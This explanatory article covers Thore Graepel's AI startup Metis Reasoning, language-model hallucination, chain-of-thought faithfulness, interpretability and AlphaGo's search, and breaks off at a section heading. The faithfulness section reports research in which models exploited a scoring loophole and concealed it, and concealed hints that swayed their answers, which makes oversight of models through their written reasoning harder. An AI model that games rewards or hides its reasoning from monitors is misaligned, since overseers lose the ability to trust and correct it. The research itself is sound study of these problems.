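# Metis Reasoning, Thore Graepel's London AI lab

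## What Metis Reasoning announced, and who is behind it

Metis Reasoning is an artificial intelligence company in London. Thore Graepel, a machine-learning researcher who helped build the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded it with three partners and unveiled it in October 2026. The founders argue that today's language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not reason in a way that people can check or trust, and that building larger ones will not change this. They want to build a system that keeps an explicit record of its knowledge, its degree of certainty and the supporting evidence.

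Butcher broke the news late on 19 October with *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations* (2026), a report on an interview with Graepel. Tech.eu published *Former Google DeepMind top researcher launches London “compute-efficient” AI company* (2026) the next morning. That evening, Constantin's *Metis Reasoning* (2026) described "The Age of Reasoning", the white paper the company released with its launch. Graepel had made much of the paper's argument about two weeks earlier in an essay for MIT Technology Review.

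### The terms of the argument

A large language model, or language model for short, is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text, then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Each piece, called a token, is a word or part of a word. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete.

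The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers set by training. In the first stage of training, software compares the network's prediction with the token that came next in an existing document, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the weights contain whatever the model has learned, but not as statements that someone could look up or correct. A model may complete "The capital of France is" correctly every time, even though no line in the file of weights reads "Paris is the capital of France."

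A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a realistic citation to a court case that never took place. Models that predict text can easily make such errors because an invented citation can be as plausible a continuation as a real one.

Developers found that models do better on hard problems, especially in mathematics and programming, when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. This helps because each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. A chain of thought can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't report what actually led the model to its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers research in which cutting half of this text barely hurt a model's performance, a result that is hard to explain if the text carries the reasoning.

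The last term, "neuro-symbolic", describes systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic. For example, a neural network could read a doctor's letter and extract the statement that the patient takes a certain drug, and an ordinary program could then check that statement against a list of dangerous drug combinations. Graepel accepts that the label broadly fits Metis. He told Butcher that the company wants to keep the ability of neural networks to interpret language and images, and to combine it with explicit knowledge and structured reasoning. Metis therefore accepts the use of language models but objects to relying on them alone.

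### Thore Graepel

Graepel became known for his work at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, where he developed TrueSkill with Ralf Herbrich and Tom Minka in the mid-2000s. Microsoft used this rating system to match players on its Xbox Live gaming service. TrueSkill stores an estimate of each player's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every match. A newcomer's rating can jump after a single win because the system has little data on them, while the rating of a player with hundreds of matches hardly changes. Metis's current proposal also pairs estimates with their uncertainty, but for factual claims rather than players.

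He then joined DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought in 2014, and co-wrote the paper that introduced AlphaGo. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that commentators almost unanimously thought no human would have played its 37th move in the second game. Move 37 has since become shorthand for a machine finding something people had missed. Graepel relies on it heavily, and both his essay and the white paper use it to argue that AlphaGo did something language models do not.

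Graepel left DeepMind for Altos Labs, a biotechnology company that studies how to rejuvenate cells, and later returned to what had become Google DeepMind. He also holds the chair of machine learning at University College London. He left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 to start Metis.

Readers of his essay asked him why he did not pursue the idea there. His reply is included in 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), a detailed account of the essay by a Chinese technology outlet (Jiqizhixin in Latin letters). Graepel wrote that the leading laboratories are all betting on scaling, which means larger models trained with more data and computing power. In his view, reasoning that people can audit will not emerge from scale alone and needs a different architecture, and a radical idea is sometimes harder to carry out inside a large organisation. He repeated the point about scaling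 at the launch, telling Butcher that because of this focus "a lot of other research is falling by the wayside".

This account gives only one side, and it comes from somebody who now has a company to promote, but it does attribute the timing to a research disagreement. The answer disappointed Robert Sperry, the reader who had asked. He had expected DeepMind to look harder than any other laboratory for alternatives to the transformer, the network design that language models generally use.

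### The essay and the replies to it

The essay appeared at the beginning of October under a blunt title that said, in effect, that readers should not be fooled and that language models cannot reason. On 20 October, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review was highlighting a story that exactly fits the essay's description as one of its most popular.

According to 机器之心, Graepel borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between "System 1" thinking, which is fast, intuitive and effortless, and "System 2" thinking, which is slow, deliberate and stepwise. AlphaGo had something of both, because a neural network suggested promising moves and a search then tested where they led. Graepel argues that a language model is an extreme form of System 1. He grants that writing out a chain of thought brings real gains, but in his view the model is still doing the same next-token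 prediction for longer, with no separate mechanism to check the output.

He also says that a language model has no explicit, lasting record of which hypotheses it is considering, how confident it is in each, what evidence it is weighing and which questions remain open. Its knowledge and its way of using that knowledge are mixed together in the weights. He adds that its chain of thought may be made up after the fact and may not show how the model reached its answer.

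Graepel does not think this matters much in casual conversation. He is concerned with medicine, engineering and scientific research, where people need to know how a system reached its conclusion. If a system recommends the wrong treatment, somebody has to find out whether it drew a bad inference, relied on worthless evidence or started from a false assumption, because each needs a different fix. A system that makes up its explanations afterwards cannot help with that.

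Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, praised the essay and added that real reasoning has to involve search, which he thinks language models cannot do. David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, raised the sharpest objection, pointing out that everything on Graepel's list is also true of people. Nobody can inspect the beliefs in a human mind, people's knowledge is not separate from their thinking, and they constantly invent reasons for what they have already decided. Duvenaud asked whether he himself could reason by that standard.

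Graepel answered, in effect, that people reason poorly on their own, much better with pen and paper, and excellently only when they strictly follow the scientific method. He thought it was important to structure the process instead of following a stream of consciousness. Duvenaud immediately inferred that the right tools should improve a language model's reasoning in the same way, and asked whether that was what Graepel was planning to build.

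In this exchange, Graepel allows that external aids can turn a poor reasoner into a good one, so the claim that language models cannot reason applies only to networks without the right aids. This narrower claim is easier to defend than the headline one, but it distinguishes Metis less, since any laboratory with a language model can try to build such aids. Another reader, Daniel Grant, took Graepel's answer to mean that human reasoning amounts to an existing model plus an external system. He asked whether Graepel was then building a model whose internal reasoning would be stronger than both, or whether the question missed some nuance. Graepel had not replied by the time 机器之心 published on 4 October. His later remarks to Butcher about combining neural networks with explicit knowledge suggest that Metis is adding a system around the networks more than strengthening the reasoning inside them.

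Another reader thought the debate pointless because language models already do so much well. Graepel asked whether the models are reliable in fields where nobody can easily verify the answer, whether they have produced powerful new scientific theories, and whether the reader would let one decide their medical treatment. The reader conceded that the models were not there yet, but blamed current methods of reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) rather than the underlying design. 机器之心 took the real disagreement to be whether language models need more time and better training or a different architecture, which is probably right. The two views lead to different predictions about the next few years, so the dispute is about more than the meaning of a word.

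### The co-founders

Piers Ingram is a technology and biotechnology entrepreneur who has raised more than $350 million over his career, according to Constantin. That total is not funding for Metis. Michael Warren is a robotics expert who worked at Boeing. David Berman is head of AI at Cambridge Consultants, an engineering consultancy, and advises the British government and NATO on AI.

This mix of backgrounds suggests where the company expects to find customers. Ingram comes from a field where experiments are slow and expensive, so a system that chose the next experiment well would be worth paying for. Warren's speciality matches another of the company's stated priorities, robotics. "Robotics is a reasoning problem," Graepel told Butcher, meaning that a machine acting on its own has to understand its surroundings and reliably predict the results of its actions. Tech.eu also reported that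 Metis thinks its approach is well suited to robotics and engineering.

Metis has a team of 12, according to Constantin, who cites Tech.eu. Besides London, its white paper gives Singapore and Los Angeles as locations. The company plans to base its London office in King's Cross, a district with a cluster of AI companies.

### What the white paper claims

According to Constantin's summary, the white paper makes three complaints about language models. They hallucinate, and nobody can audit their reasoning because the chain of thought often does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Users also cannot inspect the knowledge behind an answer, because it is stored in the weights. The founders add that these belong to "a significant set of problems that no amount of scaling can solve".

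Two of the complaints, about unreliable chains of thought and knowledge buried in the weights, had already appeared in Graepel's essay. Hallucination is more prominent at the launch because a buyer may not care how a model stores its knowledge but will notice an invented legal precedent. Ingram made a similar commercial case to Tech.eu, in a remark that Constantin quotes, saying that in engineering, science, medicine and law "the arguments that the models come up with basically can't be trusted".

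The claim about scaling is strongest for the storage of knowledge, weakest for hallucination, and somewhere in between for auditing. A larger network of the same design still keeps what it has learned in its weights, so scale alone will not produce a list of facts for a user to read, although researchers may get better at interpreting the weights from outside. Hallucination comes in degrees. A model may invent facts in one answer out of ten or one out of ten thousand, and researchers would have to measure whether larger or better-trained models can bring the rate low enough for a hospital, because the design does not determine it. On auditing, next-token prediction does not guarantee a faithful chain of thought, but it does not rule one out either, and developers can try to train for it. Graepel, however, told Butcher that more scaling would never yield a trace of reasoning that people could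 audit and trust.

As a remedy, Metis proposes separating knowledge from reasoning. The system would keep its claims in an explicit record, and a separate judge would admit a new claim only when the evidence supported it. The system would choose each step by how much uncertainty that step was likely to remove. Graepel described the result as "a generalisation of AlphaGo".

He argues that this separation makes knowledge explicit, so people can inspect it, edit it and control who has access to it. By his account, a hospital could withdraw an outdated treatment guideline by changing an entry, rather than retraining a model and hoping the old advice was gone. Developers could also improve the reasoning process without changing the stored knowledge.

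Graepel makes a related argument about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running programs or using websites. When an agent does something it should not have done, its developers have little to go on apart from its chain of thought, which does not fully explain why it acted as it did. He also says that nobody can impose reliable limits on a system that works purely by predicting tokens. Explicit knowledge would give developers something definite to attach the limits to. How far it would constrain an agent depends on how much of the agent's behaviour relies on the recorded knowledge. If a neural network still proposes the actions and interprets the evidence, its weights determine part of the decision.

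The company also claims its approach will reduce costs, because a system that accumulates verified knowledge can reuse it, while a language model generates each answer afresh. Tech.eu highlighted this claim in its headline with the words "compute-efficient". The reasoning is plausible for recurring questions, but it leaves out the cost of verifying each entry, which for a claim in biology may mean weeks of laboratory work, and the cost of keeping the entry up to date.

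Graepel's ambitions extend beyond specialist uses. He told Butcher that this kind of system could ultimately "replace all existing AI systems", because people want AI that is reliable, safe and auditable.

### The prototype, the timetable and the money

Graepel says Metis has a working prototype that "can reason about PhD-level scientific problems". Scientists connected to the founders' biotechnology ventures have tested it. This is the only evidence of performance that Butcher reports, and it is weak. "PhD-level" could describe anything from an exam question for doctoral students to an open research problem, and Butcher gives no field, number of problems or success rate. The testers may well have been competent to judge the science, but they had ties to the founders.

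Graepel expects to have an "industry-hardened" version ready for external testing three to six months after the launch, between mid-January and mid-April 2027. Outside testers could then examine a system that has so far only been described, checking, for example, whether its stated certainty matches how often it is right and whether the evidence attached to a claim supports it.

Butcher wrote that Graepel "is understood to be raising a big round" from venture capital firms, wording journalists use for information that nobody has confirmed on the record. Butcher gave no amount and named no investors.

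When Metis launched, it had not released its system or published any independent benchmark, meaning a standard set of tasks on which outsiders could compare the system with others. Nobody outside the company's circle could therefore say whether the prototype makes fewer errors than the language models it is supposed to improve on, or what it costs to run.

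## Today's language models: are the three complaints true?

Outsiders cannot yet test Metis's prototype, but they can test the language models it competes with, and researchers' measurements have confirmed all three faults the company lists. It is harder to tell whether larger models would fix these faults, because each has a different cause.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues, traces hallucination to two causes, one in each stage of training. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

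In the first stage, a network learns to imitate a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so models seldom misspell words. But a private person's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, so if the date is missing from the training text, all 365 dates look equally plausible and 364 are wrong. The network still has to continue the sentence "Her birthday is", and the most likely kind of continuation is a date.

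Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a theorem by comparing writing with an easier task, which is to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. The statements are an even mix of true text and random errors. Any language model can do the sorting if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above a set threshold. The rate at which the model writes false statements then has a lower limit:

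error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ invalid answers) − δ

For a birthday the second term is tiny, because there are only two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies at that threshold, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero. The limit therefore depends mainly on the sorting error. On birthdays that the training text never mentions, a model can sort dates no better than chance, so its sorting error is close to one half and the lower limit on its error rate is close to 100%.

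Facts that appear only once are a problem too. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, the theorem predicts that a model will give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of a sample that had turned up only once to estimate how much the sample had missed.

Two details of the proof matter for Metis. The proof does not depend on next-token prediction or the transformer design, so any system that learns to match the distribution of text would face the same limit. It also covers only the base model, which is the network after the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would imitate human text poorly,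 so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

According to Kalai and colleagues, the second stage of training often teaches a model to guess when it should say "I don't know", because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right. Guessing scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better choice, as it would be even at 1%. If a wrong answer loses a point, the 20% guess scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 on average, and "I don't know" is the better choice.

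The effect on a whole exam is large. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 right. Without a penalty, the model that always guesses scores 68 on average and the one that abstains scores 60. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the guesser's average falls to 60 + 8 − 32 = 36, while the other model still scores 60. A developer who keeps whichever model scores higher will therefore keep the guesser without the penalty, but not with it.

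Test-makers can set the penalty for a wrong answer to suit the stakes. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of one point, 75% gives three (the paper prints two by mistake) and 90% gives nine. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the threshold in the question, and to do so in the main tests that developers compete on, because a few extra tests for hallucination would have too little influence. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

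There is some direct evidence that the second stage worsens a model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after the first stage and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. So the network did contain usable information about its own uncertainty, and later training degraded it.

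Changing the reward can also undo some of the harm. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know" when uncertain. A moderate reward cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Adjusting the size of the reward shifted the balance between answering more questions and making fewer errors.

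### How often they guess

Telling a finished model to be careful is much less effective than training it to be. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a test of 6,000 hard factual questions in law, health, software and other fields. They built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. One question asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The models cannot search the web. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention counts as zero. The models are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but many still guess.

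The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. The rest are questions it answered only partially or not at all. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are false.

The figures below are for the revised version of the test in late October 2026. They come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the company's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, or are calculated from those numbers. Google makes the two Gemini models, and Anthropic, another leading AI company, makes the two Claude models.

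| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a hallucination rate of 50%. These systems all come from leading laboratories within a few months of one another, yet their rates range from 4% to 69%. The model with the most right answers has the highest rate. In every hundred questions, Opus 5.5 gets about 17 more right than Argon and about 15 more wrong, so their scores are nearly equal if a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one. In a hospital, though, the extra wrong answers might do far more harm than the extra right ones do good. With the nine-point penalty for a 90% threshold, the same answers would give Argon about 29 points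 and Opus 5.5 about minus 91, though a model told about the harsher penalty might answer less often.

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with downloadable weights, whose size is public, the larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently guess less. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5, at its high setting, got 39% right and had a rate of 81%. Size does help indirectly, because a model that can answer more questions correctly has fewer occasions to guess. At a constant hallucination rate of 50%, raising the share of right answers from 40% to 65% lowers the share of wrong ones from 30% to 17.5%.

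Newer models don't always guess less either. Claude Opus 5 had more knowledge than its predecessor but also answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same pattern in Claude Fable 5.1. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from its predecessor's 63.6%, which cancelled out the gain from its greater knowledge.

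Google's models changed in the opposite direction. *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, from The Decoder, reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the first version of the test. Gemini 4 Argon's rate on that version was 15%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), even though its share of correct answers was 5 percentage points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. The rate improved because the model had become much more likely to leave a question unanswered, not because it knew more.

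The best net score has also climbed quickly. In November 2025 only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. By the end of October 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 54. The questions had changed in between, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored on average two points lower on the new set, so easier questions don't explain the rise. The company's main ranking now also gives 5% of its weight to avoiding hallucination. This is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed, but the ranking still gives twice as much weight to the number of right answers on this test.

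These figures do not measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, and barred the web search that many products offer. Each answer is also a name, a date or a number. A test of isolated facts cannot measure the problem Ingram complained about at the launch, that an argument in engineering or law may have every fact correct and still reach a conclusion that does not follow.

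### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

An auditor trying to find out whether a bad conclusion came from a bad inference would naturally start with the chain of thought, which researchers often treat as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a paper from Oxford, examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and found that 244, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI, presented the technique as a way to make a model interpretable.

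The best-known test of that assumption is Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and others were hidden in a visual pattern or a piece of code. The researchers kept the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint had evidently influenced it, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

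Usually the chain of thought did not mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. In the rest, the chain of thought gave an argument for the answer but left out the hint that had led the model to it. Further reinforcement learning on hard problems made the chains more faithful at first, but the gains soon levelled off. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score illegitimately. The models learned to use it, and in most of the tasks their chains of thought almost never mentioned it.

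If a model rarely mentions a hint it used, that does not prove the rest of its chain of thought is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint, since any written account of a decision leaves something out. A doctor's notes may give the real grounds for a diagnosis and omit the colleague's remark that first suggested it, though the omission still matters to an auditor if the colleague was wrong. The paper's experiments used small models with three to eight billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the leading models.

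The hint test may also be becoming less useful. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used the planted clues much less often than earlier models, which left fewer cases to examine. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* argues that the method has not stopped working. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a comparison in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. That comparison used only one kind of hint.

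Most real questions contain no planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions of this kind. It asked them, for example, whether one river is longer than another, and then asked again with the rivers swapped. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so one of the arguments had to be wrong. Where this happened systematically, the researchers inferred that the model had leaned towards an answer first and fitted the argument to it. They found this in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, but in 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

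The same Claude model looks unfaithful three times out of four in one study and almost never in the other because the studies count different things. Chen and colleagues took cases where something had already swayed the model and measured how often the text showed it. Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions among all the pairs of questions they asked, so their method misses cases where a model answers consistently for reasons it doesn't give. Together, the results suggest that the better models rarely invent arguments on plain questions, but that when something improper does sway an answer, the text is unlikely to show it.

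How much the model needs the text also matters. In a reply to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that taking a hint requires almost no thought. A network can do it in a single pass from the input to the next token, without writing anything down. But in a long calculation, the network has to write out intermediate results to use them later.

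METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It examined whether the chain of thought contains enough information for practical monitoring, which requires less than a complete account of every step. The researchers gave models questions they could not answer without a clue, and varied the difficulty of the clues. When a clue was so complicated that the model needed its chain of thought to use it, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model had used the clue, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report*. METR therefore recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model works on, rather than as the story of how it reached its answer.

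This result weakens Graepel's complaint for the tasks most important to his case, such as diagnosing a rare disease or designing a bridge, because they take many steps. But it doesn't remove the complaint. METR's monitor had to detect that a model was using a clue, whereas an engineer tracing a fault has to know which of twenty steps the conclusion depended on. A mistaken assumption can also enter in a single pass, as a hint does, and then shape all the careful reasoning that follows. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that the leading models were becoming harder to oversee through their written reasoning.

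### Reading and editing the weights

If the text is an incomplete guide, the alternative is to look inside the network. Interpretability research tries to do this, and it has made more progress than the phrase "buried in the weights" suggests.

Individual numbers in a network mean little, so researchers look for recurring patterns of activity, called features, that correspond to recognisable ideas. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). One became active whenever the model was given text about the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, or pictures of it. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. That experiment matters more than the feature's match with a topic, because it showed that the feature affected what the model wrote.

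*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), also from Anthropic, traces chains of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to the answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model had taken an intermediate step inside its network, and the researchers could find and alter that step.

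The same study shows how much a model's explanation can differ from its actual computation. To add 36 and 59, the network used one path to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, though the question contained no hint or trick. The training text includes many explanations of how people add, but none of this network's method.

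The researchers also found part of the mechanism behind hallucination. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one set of features made the model more likely to decline to answer, and features for familiar names suppressed that set. When a name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model had learned little about it, the model could invent an answer. This fits the calibration results for GPT-4, which also has some information about the limits of its knowledge but doesn't always use it well.

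These methods fall well short of an audit. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it covered only a fraction of what the network was doing. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person hours. A researcher can check whether a model contains a feature for Texas, but a hospital has no comparable way to find out everything a model has learned about a drug, and from which trials, because training does not keep a link between what is in the weights and the documents it came from.

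In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) also found that they could edit a single fact in a model by adjusting the weights in one layer. The edited model could then place a famous landmark in a different city, even when the question was reworded.

However, changing one fact can make others out of date. If a footballer moves to a new club, for example, the league and the home city may change too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found that editing methods often left such related facts unchanged. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that as edits accumulated, the model slowly lost earlier edits and general abilities, and then collapsed.

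On this evidence, Graepel's example of the outdated treatment guideline is fair. A hospital that edited the old advice out of the weights would have to check whether the model still recommended the old dose, warned of the old side effects or advised the old follow-up.

But Cohen and colleagues got better results on their test with a much simpler method than with the editing methods. They left the weights alone and put the new fact into the text that the model read before answering. Any hospital can do the same with a current guideline. The result supports Metis's view that knowledge people need to correct belongs outside the network, but it also shows that ordinary language models can already use knowledge kept there. The added text doesn't delete the old version, which stays in the weights and may resurface when the new guideline doesn't cover the question or the model overlooks it.

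### What scale has not done, and what it cannot do

The white paper's strongest claim is that no amount of scaling can solve these problems. Failure so far isn't enough evidence for that, and past claims about what language models can't do have often been wrong. According to Quanta Magazine, a team at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models on surprisingly simple problems, and soon afterwards models were winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

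The results that seem to prove hallucination is unavoidable cover only the first stage of training, which produces a base model. Base models are not sold as medical advisers. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) showed that a model that predicts text well should produce falsehoods even under ideal conditions, and the 2025 theorem extends that work. The theorem still applies to a larger network with the same training goal, although more data may reduce the number of facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala are two of the four researchers who wrote in 2025 that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

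*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists the reward for guessing as a fundamental limit, but people choose scoring rules and can change them for a model of any size. The paper's objection that models cannot tell ignorance from real ambiguity is stronger. Good calibration gives the total level of doubt but not its source, which a user needs to know to decide whether looking something up would help.

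In these measurements, size alone has not made models guess less, but one language model, Gemini 4, guesses far less than its predecessors. Google does not publish the sizes of these models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from training. The drop in the number of questions answered suggests that it came from training. If so, Metis is right that scale did not fix the problem but wrong to imply that fixing it requires a different architecture. A system that leaves half the questions unanswered has solved only part of the problem, and no one has shown that a model can be as cautious as Argon while knowing as much as Fable 5.1.

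No theorem of this kind settles the question of auditing. The closest thing to an experiment on scale is the finding by Chen and colleagues that the benefits of further training levelled off, and it covers only one method and one generation of models. But there is reason to expect scale to make auditing harder. METR's encouraging result depends on tasks that a model cannot do without writing things down. If a larger network can do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will meet that condition, and the written reasoning will reveal less even if nobody has trained the model to hide anything. This is a reason not to rely on scale, but it does not rule out rewarding faithful reasoning directly, or building systems in which the answer has to depend on the written steps.

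The word "cannot" holds without much qualification only for the complaint about knowledge buried in the weights, and a larger network also gives interpretability researchers more to decipher. But this limit applies to the network by itself, and a developer can connect a language model of any size to documents that people can read and correct. The open question for Metis is how much of the reasoning its system can move out of the network along with the facts.

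## AlphaGo: how search found Move 37

Graepel calls Metis "a generalisation of AlphaGo", referring to how AlphaGo split the work between neural networks and a separate search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) lists Graepel among the eight people who designed and built that search.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible games. No computer can examine them all, so a program has to ignore most of the moves in each position and stop following most lines of play long before the game would end. AlphaGo had a separate network to help with each task.

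### The two networks

The policy network narrows the choice of moves by giving each legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues trained it to predict the human player's move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. It predicted 57% of the moves correctly, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. This training resembles the first stage of training a language model, with moves in place of tokens.

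With the value network, AlphaGo doesn't have to play every line to the end. The network takes a position and returns a number from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), so 0.2 means about a 60% chance of winning. To produce training data, the researchers first improved a copy of the policy network by trial and error. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game a training program adjusted it to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. It eventually beat the original in more than 80% of games. The improved copy then played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from a single position in each game.

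Oddly, AlphaGo played better when its search used move suggestions from the original network, which only imitated people, than when it used suggestions from the improved copy. A search needs alternatives to compare, and Silver and colleagues presume that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas training for wins concentrates on the single best one.

### How the search chooses what to examine

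The search builds a tree with the current position at its root and a branch for each move. It runs thousands of simulations, each following branches from the root to a position at the edge of the tree. The program evaluates that position in two ways. The value network estimates who is winning, and a much cruder move-picker, which takes only two millionths of a second per move, plays the game out to the end. The program averages the two results and adds the average to the running record of every move on the path, so the estimate for an early move reflects everything the search has found beyond it.

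At each branch, the simulation follows the move with the highest Q + u, where

u = c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

- Q is the average result of all simulations that have gone through this move.
- P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gave it.
- n is the number of times the search has visited this move.
- N is the number of visits to all the moves from this position together.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Silver and colleagues set it to 5.

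Q favours moves that have turned out well. The bonus u favours moves that the policy network rated highly and the search has hardly examined. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, and the bonuses of the other moves slowly grow as N rises.

Suppose the search considers only two moves in a position, the first with a prior of 0.5 and the second with a prior of 0.0001. Both start with Q = 0, and the first move's Q stays at 0. The factors c and √N are the same for both moves, so the search compares 0.5 ÷ (1 + n) for the first move, where n is its number of visits, with 0.0001 for the unvisited second move. These are equal when 1 + n = 0.5 ÷ 0.0001 = 5,000, so the search doesn't try the second move until it has visited the first about 5,000 times.

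If that one visit returns a value of 0.2, the outsider's score rises to about 0.22, while the favourite's is about 0.04. The search then switches to the outsider and keeps visiting it as long as the results stay good. If later visits find a strong reply, Q falls and the search goes back to the favourite. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest Q, so a single lucky estimate cannot decide the move. In this example the outsider would need roughly another 5,000 visits to overtake the favourite.

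The example leaves out some details, such as how AlphaGo rescaled the policy network's probabilities before using them, so 5,000 is not an estimate for any real game. But it shows how a search can choose a move that the network guiding it gave a very low probability.

### What found Move 37

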